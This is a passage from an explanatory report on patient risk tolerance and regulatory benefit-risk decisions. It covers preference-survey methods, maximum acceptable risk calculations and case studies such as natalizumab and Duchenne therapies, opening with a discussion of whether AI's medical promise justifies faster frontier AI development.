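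Rare side effects also limit how quickly drugs can be tested. Even a perfect cure must be tested on about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of revealing a fatal reaction that strikes one person in 1,000. A dying patient can sensibly ignore a risk that small, so trials for the terminally ill can be shorter than trials for healthy people. AI could therefore speed up treatments for the dying more than prevention, if it finds drugs with large effects. No AI-designed drug has yet shown such an effect in a large trial against a fatal disease.

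Pierson's argument rests only partly on pessimism about AI's medical benefits. She would welcome ever more powerful AI if all it did was cure cancer, but she thinks society is unprepared for its other effects. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) lists jobs, inequality, surveillance and warfare among her concerns, and reports that she would personally wait longer for medical advances to allow time to deal with these problems.

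Her preference also roughly fits the break-even calculation. Despite the mutation, her chance of dying in the next year is probably well below 2.2%, the level at which haste became worthwhile in the earlier example, and she may have decades to lose. She is unusually well informed, but her situation is closer to Sam's than to Irene's.

### Medical progress without the general race

If specialised tools could deliver the cures, society might slow development of general AI without making patients wait. Specialised tools have delivered much of the benefit so far. Insilico built its own software to find rentosertib's target and design the drug. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, a program that reads breast scans reduced cancers that appeared between routine screenings by 12%, BioWorld reported in February 2026.

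The physician Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. In an interview for Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she argues that AI companies justify this race with a false promise. Her project's plan, *The Roadmap Forward*, would expand the use of existing AI tools, give more patients access to the best current care and remove obstacles to new treatments.

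Such a programme would probably preserve many of the gains expected in the next few years, but it might lose the largest ones. Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can run a whole research project, which takes much broader abilities than reading scans. General systems are already useful in medicine too. Pierson's doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, and now they describe what they want in plain English and let AI do the rest. If work on stronger systems paused, they could keep using today's tools but wouldn't get better ones.

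Medical AI has its own dangers, because knowledge that helps researchers design a drug can also help someone make a biological weapon. Pierson writes that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it feared such misuse and temporarily stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. The restriction made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

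Faster trials would help patients without any new AI. Rentosertib's two-year wait for phase 3 suggests that some of the delay has little to do with biology. Funding more trial centres, recruiting participants faster and talking to regulators earlier might save as much time as AI did at the design stage. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials unnecessarily.

Wider access to experimental drugs could help even sooner, and patients can already get some unapproved drugs legally. The patient who takes such a drug bears most of the risk, so Irene could try one without endangering Sam. Her chances would still be poor, since most drugs that enter trials fail.

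### People with months, years and decades left

Changing the pace of frontier AI would probably make very little difference to people with months to live. Suppose Irene's cure would give her 20 more years, and is four years away on the faster course and five on the slower one. If her remaining life averages one year, and the risks of catastrophe are the same as before, the faster course adds only about two and a half months to her life expectancy, because she has only about a 1.8% chance of living four years and a 0.7% chance of living five. She would still prefer the faster course, but she has much less at stake than in the original example, where the cure was ten months away and the faster course was worth about 17 years to her. Access to drugs that already exist would matter more to her.

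People who expect to live several more years have a better case for faster AI. They include patients with slowly fatal diseases and many people in their seventies and eighties who are not terminally ill. An American aged 75 has roughly a three-in-four chance of living another seven years, long enough to benefit if Amodei is right and powerful AI arrives soon. The yearly risk of death at that age is also high enough that a year's delay would meaningfully reduce the chance of living to benefit.

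Sam has decades left, so he is the most likely to be alive when the cures arrive, whichever pace society chooses. A year's delay would therefore make little difference to him, although some people his age, whom nobody can identify in advance, will fall ill just too early and die because of the delay.

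## How regulators measure and combine the risks patients accept

Many people would refuse a gamble whose risk was well below their break-even level, so regulators and companies mostly ask patients what risks they would accept from hypothetical treatments. It would be unethical to expose people to different chances of death to see which they would tolerate.

*Risky Business*, by Cheng, Cornelius and colleagues, reviews 60 studies of how people trade medical benefits against risks. Of these, 43 used discrete choice experiments and 11 used the threshold technique, in which researchers vary a single risk until the respondent's answer changes. Swing weighting, in which people score the importance of different improvements, is less common.

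The sample questions below all concern an imaginary treatment for a fatal lung disease. The treatment might extend a patient's life by a year or two, but it might also kill the patient early or put them in hospital.

### How researchers put the question

In a discrete choice experiment, nobody asks the patient directly how much risk is acceptable. One pair of treatments might look like this:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
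|---|---|---|
| Extra life | 2 years | 1 year |
| Chance that the treatment kills you | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a hospital stay | 10% | 20% |

Researchers call the rows attributes and the values in them levels. They plan the pairs in advance so that the levels vary separately. If the treatment that added more life always carried the higher risk of death, researchers could not tell from the answers how much each attribute mattered. One choice reveals little about a patient, but statisticians can estimate a weight for each attribute from the pattern over many choices, according to a presentation at EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians.

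The threshold technique is more direct. A researcher might ask, "Would you take a treatment that gave you an extra year of life but had a 2% chance of killing you?" If the patient agrees, the researcher raises the risk to 4%. If the patient now refuses, the researcher tries 3%. A patient who accepts 3% has a maximum acceptable risk between 3% and 4%.

*Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* used this technique with people whose close relatives had rheumatoid arthritis. Participants imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A year of preventive treatment would cut that chance to 20%. The researchers then raised or lowered one side-effect risk, holding the others constant, until the participant's answer changed.

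In swing weighting, the patient imagines a bad treatment that adds no life and has a 6% chance of killing them and a 30% chance of putting them in hospital. The researcher asks, "If you could add a year of life, remove the risk of death or remove the risk of a hospital stay, which would you do first?" Suppose the patient removes the risk of death. That improvement scores 100 points, and the patient scores the others against it, giving perhaps 50 to the extra year and 25 to removing the hospital risk. Since removing six percentage points of death risk is worth 100 points, removing three is worth 50, so this patient values it as much as an extra year of life.

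Each method has drawbacks. Discrete choice experiments resemble real decisions but usually need a large sample, which may not exist for a rare disease. The threshold technique finds each person's limit in a few questions, but the first number the researcher mentions may influence the answer. Swing weighting can work with few people, but they must express their preferences as numbers. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, which compares the two methods among people with diabetes, notes a lack of guidance on which method suits which decision. The FDA has since added an appendix on choosing a method to its advice for device makers, according to Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*.

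### From choices to a maximum acceptable risk

To analyse a discrete choice experiment, statisticians assume that each treatment has a value V to the patient, which they find by adding up the weights of its attributes. Real choices also depend on things that the survey leaves out, so the model predicts only the probability of each choice. In the standard version, the probability that a patient chooses treatment A over treatment B is

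P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Suppose the answers suggest that an extra year of life is worth 1.2 units, and that each percentage point of death risk takes away 0.4 units. The maximum acceptable risk is the added risk r at which the harm exactly cancels the benefit:

0.4 × r = 1.2, so r = 1.2 / 0.4 = 3 percentage points

In general, the maximum acceptable risk is the value of the benefit divided by the value lost for each percentage point of risk. The units have no meaning by themselves, so doubling both values would still give an answer of three percentage points.

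That figure is the added risk of death at which the model predicts an even split, not a cutoff that all patients share. The model predicts that patients would choose the extra year 77% of the time with no added risk, 50% of the time at three percentage points and 31% of the time at five.

The simple division also assumes that every percentage point of risk matters equally. If each of the first two points subtracted 0.4 units of value but each further point subtracted 0.8, the maximum acceptable risk would fall from 3 to 2.5 points. Equal gains in benefit can also differ in value. *Patient Benefit-Risk Tradeoffs for Radioactive Iodine-Refractory Differentiated Thyroid Cancer Treatments* found that the value of more time before the cancer grew depended on how much time the patient started with.

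When a treatment has several risks, how much of one risk patients would accept depends on the others. If each percentage point of hospital risk counts as 0.05 units of harm, patients would accept 3 more points of death risk for the extra year with hospital risk unchanged, or 24 more points of hospital risk with death risk unchanged. Someone who checked those limits separately might approve a treatment that reached both, even though its harms would total 2.4 units, twice the value of the extra year.

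Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) warn in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that conventional figures can mislead decision-makers in this way. They propose reporting the combinations of risks that patients would accept together. In the lung example, if a treatment carried a 2% risk of death, patients would accept at most 8 points of hospital risk.

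### The weight-loss survey and the Maestro device

The FDA first tried to use such numbers in an approval decision when it reviewed weight-loss devices. With RTI International, a research institute, the agency surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. They chose repeatedly between hypothetical devices that differed in attributes such as the amount of weight lost, how long the loss lasted and the chance of dying.

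The researchers used the answers to build a tool for FDA staff, who can enter a device's risks to find the smallest weight loss that would make it acceptable, or enter a weight loss to find the highest acceptable risk of death. In one example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 0.01% chance of death, or one in 10,000, only if it led to a loss of about 10% of total body weight that lasted five years. A more cautious patient would need a larger loss.

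The 10% that these patients require has to compensate them for the device's other drawbacks as well as for a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Some people would want a substantial benefit before agreeing to any implant, even one that could not kill them. This may partly explain why the patients seem very cautious for people whom the researchers describe as risk-tolerant.

The tool soon mattered for the Maestro, an implant that reduces hunger by sending electrical pulses to the vagus nerve in the abdomen. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence, describes a 239-patient trial. After a year, patients with a working device had lost 24.4% of their excess weight, compared with 15.9% for those with a sham device. The difference of 8.5 percentage points missed the trial's target of ten. Serious complications related to the device or the operation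 affected 3.7% of patients, well under the 15% limit, and nobody died.

The FDA approved the Maestro on 14 January 2015 even though the device had missed its effectiveness targets. The agency relied partly on the survey, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*. RTI International calls this the first time a patient preference study affected the approval of a new device. The approval covered adults with a BMI of 40 to 45, or of 35 to 39.9 with a related illness, who had failed a supervised weight-loss programme.

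Comparing the survey's figures with the trial's did not settle the matter. A person 1.70 metres tall with a BMI of 42 weighs about 121 kilograms. If excess weight means weight above a BMI of 25, the average result in the trial would be a loss of about 12 kilograms for this person, or 10% of body weight. That roughly meets the risk-tolerant patient's requirement, but the requirement was for five years and the trial had measured the loss over one. Patients with the sham device also lost weight, so the working device's advantage for this person would be only about 4 kilograms.

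The device's risk was also uncertain. About 160 people received the working device, too few to distinguish a 0.01% chance of death from a 1% chance. The FDA still had to judge how risky the device was, even with a survey of how much risk patients would accept.

### What people with serious illnesses accept

Patients with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries that supply the legs, said they would accept far larger risks. The disease can make walking painful and sometimes leads to amputation. In *Means Can Be Deceiving*, Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) asked 249 people to choose between devices for reopening blocked arteries. One device made a repeat procedure less likely but raised the risk of dying within five years above a baseline of 8%. On average, the largest increase people said they would accept was 13.0 percentage points in the discrete choice experiment and 13.8 with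 the threshold technique, for a total risk of about 21% to 22%.

That result is hard to take at face value, because a 13-point increase in the risk of death is a lot to accept to avoid another operation. Some respondents may have imagined the operation more vividly than the risk. Others may have understood the question but dreaded going back to hospital.

Kidney failure is a clearer case of a fatal illness, because patients die without dialysis or a transplant. Patients on home hemodialysis normally need a trained partner with them, since rare accidents can be serious. One manufacturer used the threshold technique with 142 patients to find out whether they would accept the added risk of treating themselves alone. Some would, and the FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* reports that the study informed the agency's decision to allow it. Those patients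 wanted treatment to be easier to get, and many could have continued with a partner or at a clinic.

A maximum acceptable risk applies only to the benefit and harm patients were asked about, so none of these figures measures the risk the same patients would accept for a cure.

### When the average hides a minority

A device with a 4% risk of death looks unacceptable if patients will accept 3.1% on average. But suppose that average comes from two groups with very different limits:

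| Group | Share of patients | Maximum acceptable risk | Choice at a 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 1% | Refuse |
| Tolerant | 30% | 8% | Accept |

If 1,000 patients have the disease, 300 of them would want the device. A regulator who rejects it because of the average denies those 300 a treatment they consider worth the risk. Approval does not harm the other 700 as long as they understand the risk and can refuse the device.

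The average can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the tolerant group would accept 15% instead of 8%, the average limit would rise to 5.2% and the device would seem acceptable to the typical patient, even though the same 700 people would still refuse it. A regulator therefore needs to know what share of patients have a maximum acceptable risk above the product's actual risk.

According to Ho, Saha and colleagues (2016) in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks*, a major use of preference studies is to help regulators decide whether to approve a device for everyone with a condition or only for patients who think its benefits exceed its risks.

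Statisticians estimate that share in two main ways. One is to sort respondents into a few classes whose members choose similarly, and estimate each class's size and weights. The table above could be the result of such an analysis. The other is to assume that people's weights vary smoothly and estimate their distribution. Suppose the median patient would accept a risk of at most 2%, and a few would accept much more. If these limits followed a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the average limit would be 3.3%, but 24% of patients would accept a risk of 4% and about 5% would accept 10%.

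Even the average risk that patients accept depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose two patients both value an extra year at 1.2 units. One loses 0.2 units for each percentage point of risk and the other loses 0.6, so the most risk they would accept for that year is 6% and 2%, an average of 4%. An analyst who first averaged their losses per point would get 0.4 units and a limit of 3%.

Researchers often collect information on how preferences differ between people but don't report it. Cheng and colleagues found that 36 of the 60 studies in their review allowed preferences to vary smoothly between people, yet 21 reported a single risk tolerance for everyone.

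Identifying the patients who would accept a treatment's risks is harder than counting them. Sometimes a medical measurement can identify them. The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown* (2026) describes a hypothetical knee implant from the FDA's guidance that helped patients as a whole less than expected but did more for those with the worst pain and disability. A preference study confirmed that those patients found the benefits worth the risks, so the FDA could approve the implant for them alone. But a blood test cannot show how much risk a patient will accept, and Ho and colleagues note that preference studies generally cannot predict an individual's preferences. When no measurement can identify the right patients, the label has to explain the trade-off well enough for patients and doctors to work out which group the patient belongs to.

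Some of the spread may also be measurement error. The two methods Sutphin and colleagues compared gave averages within one percentage point of each other, but their results differed by more than two points for 48.2% of individuals. If everyone's true limit were a 3% risk and the survey measured it badly, some people would appear to accept a 6% risk and others none. An analyst might mistake that error for a tolerant minority. The case for approving a product that most patients would refuse therefore depends on the spread, which is the least certain part of the results.

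### What regulators expect of a preference study

FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) is the agency's current advice for medical devices, published on 30 March 2026 to replace a version from 2016. It is not binding, and companies need not submit preference studies. Drug regulators and industry experts from several regions have drafted a similar guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates rules for testing medicines. They endorsed the draft for consultation in November 2025, and it appeared in the United States as FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*.

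E22 is not yet final. In June 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the comments it had received, which were to go to the expert group revising the text. The final guideline is expected in 2027, according to *ICH E22* from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics.

Both documents call for a sample that represents the patients who would use the product. Recruiting through advocacy groups or specialist clinics can attract people who aren't typical of those patients, and E22 asks for particular attention to groups who may have different preferences and be less likely to take part. Very ill patients are one example, since many are too tired or too close to death to complete a long survey. A study that misses them could misjudge the risk tolerance of the people with the most at stake. E22 says that people with severe disease may be more or less willing than less sick patients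 to accept a drug's risks.

By this standard, the weight-loss survey was an imperfect match for the Maestro decision. It included anyone with a BMI of 30 or more, whereas the approval covered only people with a BMI of 35 or more. Heavier people who had already failed a weight-loss programme may have been willing to accept more risk than the survey's average respondent.

The E22 drafters say that caregivers' preferences differ from patients' and cannot replace them. For example, a daughter may want her father to try everything when he would rather avoid another operation. European and American drug companies want the guideline to cover studies of caregivers too, according to RAPS's *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies*.

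Some patients cannot answer for themselves. *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for a group of inherited disorders, accepted answers from patients' representatives. Hogan Lovells report that the FDA accepted a study of parents' preferences when a company was designing a trial of ear tubes for children. Using such answers makes sense when no better ones are available, provided that researchers report them separately.

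The wording of a survey can change its results. Through an effect called framing, a treatment that "saves 90 of 100 patients" may appeal more than one under which "10 of 100 patients die", though the two descriptions mean the same thing. Respondents can also be influenced by a number they have already seen, which is called anchoring, so a threshold question that starts at 10% may produce higher limits than one that starts at 1%. E22 asks researchers to minimise both effects, to avoid calling any level "good" or "bad", and to watch for answers that depend on question order.

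Researchers also have to check that people understood what they read. The FDA recommends tutorials and comprehension quizzes for surveys that patients complete on their own, according to The FDA Group. The E22 draft suggests including a question in which one option is worse in every way, to catch people who misunderstood or are answering at random. It also suggests timing the answers and checking for fake participants generated by AI. A wrong answer does not prove that a respondent should be removed, so researchers who drop anyone from the main analysis should also report the results with everyone included.

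Both documents discourage extrapolating beyond the levels that patients saw. Suppose the lung survey tested risks of death up to 5%, and a better drug then offered a benefit worth 2.4 units. Dividing by 0.4 gives a maximum acceptable risk of 6%, which nobody in the survey considered. The researchers could report that patients seem willing to accept a 5% risk, but they would have no good evidence about higher risks. People may regard risks above some level quite differently, and a straight line fitted to the smaller risks would not show the change.

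The FDA rejects studies it considers badly made. Pfizer submitted one to support tanezumab, an osteoarthritis painkiller that could damage joints. The company said that patients were more willing to accept that risk than opioid dependency. According to Pink Sheet's *Patient Preference Data*, the FDA found key flaws in the survey's design, sample and content.

Companies decide whether to submit preference studies, so a company could run one, dislike the result and keep it private. E22 suggests, but does not require, that researchers may want to register their plans publicly in advance, which would make a missing study easier to notice.

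Good evidence of this kind still affects few decisions. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed device decisions that had included it by 2020. In 2026, Hogan Lovells still described the FDA's record of relying on it as limited.

### Whether the answers can be trusted

The most convincing test of a preference survey would be to offer the same people the real treatment and see whether they took it. This is difficult because the real product rarely matches any option in the survey, and a patient's health may have changed by the time it arrives. A doctor's advice or a spouse's fear can also affect the real decision. In 2016, Ho and colleagues listed ways to validate preference studies among the subjects that still needed research.

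Sutphin and colleagues found close averages with two survey methods, which suggests that the result did not come from a quirk of one method. This agreement is weaker evidence of the risk people would accept when actually facing surgery, because both exercises asked them to imagine a risk they were not running, and both could overstate what they would accept. The order of the two exercises also affected people's answers, but the averages stayed within a percentage point of each other after the researchers adjusted for it.

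Small probabilities are especially hard to convey to respondents. A picture of 100 people with three coloured red shows a 3% risk clearly, but showing 0.01% the same way would take 10,000 people with one in red. E22 warns that respondents may simplify percentages into "low", "medium" and "high". Someone who treats both one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as "low" will give the same answer to both, and an analyst who takes that answer literally could misjudge the highest risk the person would accept by a factor of ten.

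In a 2024 study listed by the FDA, people taking discrete choice experiments understood risks better when each outcome had its own display than when one display combined them all. Better understanding may not change the average answer much, at least for larger risks. Sutphin and colleagues tried two ways of communicating risk and found no significant difference in the maximum risk people would accept.

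Regulators can rely on an imprecise survey more safely when the risk patients say they would accept is far above the product's actual risk. If patients say they would accept a 12% risk and the product's risk is 2%, approval makes sense even if the survey overstated their tolerance threefold. If the product's risk is 10%, a much smaller overstatement would reverse the conclusion. In one survey, by a company that developed an implanted pump for people with liver disease whose abdomens repeatedly fill with fluid, patients said they would tolerate greater risks than doctors had observed with the pump.

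## When regulators follow patients and when they overrule them

A survey can measure how much risk patients would accept for a benefit, but not whether a drug provides that benefit. A company needs clinical evidence to sell a new drug, while preference studies are optional. Under the draft E22 guideline, which the FDA released for comment, regulators may consider preference studies alongside evidence of safety and effectiveness but should not treat them as a replacement for it.

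### What a company must prove

FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains the legal standard for approving a drug. The agency may approve a drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective for the use described on the label. The company must show effectiveness with "substantial evidence", a test of both the quality and the quantity of its data. Since every drug can cause harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks.

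The FDA accepts more risk when a disease is serious and existing treatments are poor, and less when patients already have safer options or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent an illness. It also tolerates more uncertainty about drugs for serious rare diseases, where companies may not find enough patients for a large trial. Those companies must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works.

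Patients' views help the FDA judge how bad a disease is, which benefits matter and which risks are worth taking. According to Johnson and Zhou's *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments*, the agency's device centre proposed guidelines for using numerical preference data, while its drug centre took a more qualitative approach. The 2023 guidance still describes the framework for drugs as qualitative, so the FDA has no formula for turning the maximum risk patients would accept into an approval.

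The FDA judges a drug by its effect on everyone who would take it, which can conflict with what an individual patient wants. Suppose a drug gives ten more years of life to 50 of every 1,000 patients but kills 80 others who would have lived another ten years. The FDA would refuse it because it takes away more years than it adds, even if some patients wanted to take the chance. If a blood test could pick out 100 of the 1,000 patients, including all 50 who would benefit, the drug would kill only about four of those 100, and the FDA could approve it for that group alone.

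### Natalizumab, the drug that patients won back

Multiple sclerosis (MS) damages the brain and spinal cord, often in sudden relapses, and gradually disables many patients. In November 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, based on one year of trial data. Robert Temple, then a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, reports in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (2014) that the drug reduced relapses by 68% and worsening disability by 42% compared with a placebo.

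Four months after the approval, the FDA learned that two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, stopped selling natalizumab and re-examined the patients in its trials. It found a third case in someone taking the drug for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, which brought the rate to about three cases in 3,000 patients.

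Three cases in 3,000 patients left the true risk very uncertain, since that count is statistically consistent with anything from about one in 5,000 to one in 350. According to Temple, all the infected patients had taken the drug for more than two years, which few others had done, so the risk might climb as more people stayed on it.

In March 2006, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether to bring natalizumab back. Wray reports in *PR View* that more than 40 patients came, most of them to ask for the drug's return. The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML while taking natalizumab, also spoke, and the Multiple Sclerosis Association of America raised concerns because older drugs had a longer safety record. The committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back. Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, attributes the vote to the drug's effectiveness, so the testimony may have mattered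 less than emotional accounts of the meeting suggest.

Natalizumab returned to the US market in June 2006, only the second prescription drug to do so after a withdrawal, HealthDay reported. The FDA set strict conditions, listed in its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. The drug was meant for patients whom other treatments had failed, and they could not combine it with other MS treatments. Patients had to enrol in a monitoring programme, have a brain scan before starting, and see a doctor after three months, after six months and every six months thereafter. Biogen Idec also had to follow 5,000 patients for five years.

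*Multiple sclerosis patients' benefit-risk preferences*, a survey of 651 patients published in 2009, suggests that the decision matched what patients wanted. The patients chose between hypothetical treatments and would accept a 0.38% yearly risk of death or disability from PML if treatment cut their relapses from four to one and delayed the disease's progression from three years to five. Natalizumab's benefits are close to these. Its 68% cut in relapses would reduce four to 1.3, and if the chance of progression stayed constant over time, its 42% cut in that chance would lengthen an average delay of three years to about 5.2.

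The trials had recorded two cases among 1,869 MS patients treated for an average of 120 weeks, or about 0.05% a year. Patients in the survey would therefore accept roughly eight times the risk the FDA knew about in 2006. People with Crohn's disease gave higher figures. *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (Johnson, Özdemir and colleagues, 2007) found that patients would accept a yearly risk of 0.69% to 0.81% of a life-threatening side effect to go from severe symptoms to remission, but only 0.39% to 0.55% if they started from moderate symptoms.

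By September 2013 doctors had reported 401 cases of PML, and monitoring had shown who was most at risk. The table gives Temple's figures for patients who carry antibodies to the virus that causes it.

| Time on natalizumab | Never took immune-suppressing drugs | Took them before natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 3 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
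| 49–72 months | 7 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

Each row covers two years, so the highest figure is about 0.65% a year. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* (Tur, Tintoré and colleagues, 2013) reports that PML kills about 20% of those who get it and seriously disables 40% of the survivors. On those figures, the yearly risk of death or serious disability in the highest-risk group was about 0.34%, just under the survey's limit. For some patients the risk had turned out to be several times higher than it looked in 2006, while for others it was negligible. A later European study, *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab*, estimated risks from below one in 3,300 to one in 50.

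Some patients would accept more or less risk than the average limit of 0.38%. The Cleveland Clinic article *A window into patients' perceptions of the risks of multiple sclerosis therapies* quotes an editorial's concern that many MS patients seem unwilling to take any risk for what others would consider a reasonable benefit. Tur and colleagues asked patients to score, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to stay on a drug with a one-in-100 yearly risk of a serious side effect. The 114 patients on natalizumab averaged 4.3, and the 22 on milder drugs averaged 2.4.

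The researchers could not tell whether bolder patients had chosen natalizumab or whether taking it had made them bolder. Patients with worse disability were no more willing to accept risk than the others. More anxious patients were more willing, but the link was weak. Severity of illness is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a particular patient will accept, even if a sicker person often has more to gain.

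### Access to drugs before approval

Natalizumab had already passed the FDA's test of effectiveness. Patients have a weaker claim to a drug that nobody has shown to be effective. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with head and neck cancer, tried to get two experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. She did not qualify for the trials and died in 2001. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA.

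The Abigail Alliance argued that terminally ill adults with no approved options had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed phase 1 trials. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision 8–2 in 2007, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*.

The majority held that the Constitution protects only rights with deep roots in American history and found no such tradition of access to unproven drugs. The dissenters thought the case concerned a much older right, that of a person to try to save her own life. The majority left it to Congress and the FDA to decide whether wider access would be wise.

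Congress passed the Right to Try Act in 2018. Under the act, a patient with a life-threatening disease who has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial may ask a company directly for a drug that has passed phase 1. Neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to agree. The company can still refuse, and patients have used the law very little, according to companies' annual reports to the FDA.

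The FDA had rarely been the obstacle. Under an older programme called expanded access, it allowed 99% of the nearly 5,800 requests it received in the 2012 to 2015 fiscal years. A legal right to ask for an experimental drug does not solve the problems that companies often have little of it to spare and that supplying it outside a trial costs money.

### Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy destroys the muscles of boys whose bodies cannot make enough of the protein dystrophin. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. Their families have campaigned for years for access to new drugs, and the FDA has sometimes approved them on evidence its own reviewers considered too weak.

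Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is the best-known example. The main trial had only 12 boys, and the company compared them with untreated boys from other studies. In April 2016, after hearing from dozens of patients and relatives, an advisory committee voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that the trial had not shown the drug to be effective. In a later study, eteplirsen raised average dystrophin from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, considered the increase reasonably likely to help patients and approved the drug that September over her reviewers' objections.

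The reviewers doubted that the tiny increase in dystrophin from eteplirsen would delay the loss of muscle strength. Families could say with authority how much even a small delay would matter to them, but they could not establish that the drug would cause one. The European Medicines Agency refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018.

Sarepta's later treatment, Elevidys, is a gene therapy given once by infusion. The FDA approved it in 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk. A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in 2024 the agency extended the approval to most other patients, including those who could no longer walk. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled staff both times.

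In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta stopped supplying it to such patients in the United States. Under pressure from the FDA, the company also briefly halted shipments for boys who could walk. In November the FDA announced that it had withdrawn approval for patients who cannot walk and added its most prominent warning to the label. The agency now advises weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment (FDA, 2025).

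Sarepta must also follow 200 patients for at least a year, but a study of that size could easily miss a rare danger. If one patient in 500 died, the study would have only about a 33% chance of recording at least one death. The risk of death would have to be about 1.5% for that chance to reach 95%. Elevidys was still on the market in July 2026, though *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reported falling sales and new competition.

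The families who lost access were those of boys with more advanced disease. Being willing to take the risk did not make the treatment safer for these boys or prove that it would help them, even though they might seem to have the strongest reason to take it. Most of the patients are children, so their parents usually decide whether to take a risk that the boys will bear.

The FDA took a stricter line on deramiocel, a cell therapy that Capricor Therapeutics developed to slow the muscle and heart damage in Duchenne. BioCentury's *Capricor CRL breaks with FDA's pattern of regulatory flexibility in DMD* (2025) described the therapy's first rejection, in July 2025, as a departure from a series of lenient decisions. The patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy accepted that outcome calmly, writing that the process underscored the importance of strong evidence (PPMD, 2025). Capricor tried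 again with results from a larger trial, but an advisory committee voted nine to three that the company had not provided substantial evidence of effectiveness (Fidler, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, 2026).

In November 2026 the FDA rejected deramiocel a second time. It accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the rules meant to hide who was receiving the treatment and late changes to the statistical plan (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Capricor's chief executive defends the data and points out that both of its placebo-controlled trials met their main goals (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy*). A preference survey would not help decide which side is right.

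### Why limit a risk that patients accept for themselves?

One reason to overrule patients is that people cannot properly consent to a risk that nobody understands. The patients who asked for natalizumab in 2006 knew that it could kill them, but not that the danger might exceed one in 100 for some. Yet a person can accept uncertainty as well as a known risk. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of carrying a 0.1% risk of death and a 10% chance of carrying a 5% risk. The patient's overall risk of death is 0.59%, and someone willing to accept a 1% risk can sensibly take the drug.

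A regulator still has a good reason not to let everyone take such a drug at once. If 10,000 patients took it immediately and the higher risk estimate were correct, about 500 would die. If 1,000 patients took it first, about 50 would die at the higher risk and about one at the lower, so doctors would see the difference before the other 9,000 started treatment. This argument depends more on the chance to learn than on consent, and it supports gradual release with close monitoring more than an outright ban. It is strongest for treatments like Elevidys, because nobody can reverse a gene therapy infusion after the first signs of trouble.

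A second worry is that sellers can exploit desperate people. In the 1970s thousands of American cancer patients took laetrile, a substance made from apricot pits, and many states legalised it. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal drug law contained no exception for the terminally ill. When researchers later tested laetrile on 178 patients, they found no meaningful benefit, and some patients had dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood.

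Those patients may have been rational about the trade-off, since a dying person can reasonably accept a large risk for a real chance of survival. But they were wrong about the chance, and no risk is worth taking if the true benefit is zero. This is a strong argument for making companies prove their claims, but a weaker one for stopping a well-informed patient who knows that a drug will probably fail.

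Suppose someone with a year to live is offered a drug that has a 10% chance of adding five years and a 5% chance of killing them immediately. The chance of success adds about six months to their life expectancy, and the risk of death subtracts about 18 days. If success would add only three months, the expected gain falls to about nine days, and taking the drug would lower their life expectancy. Patients could make this calculation themselves, but only with honest figures for the benefit.

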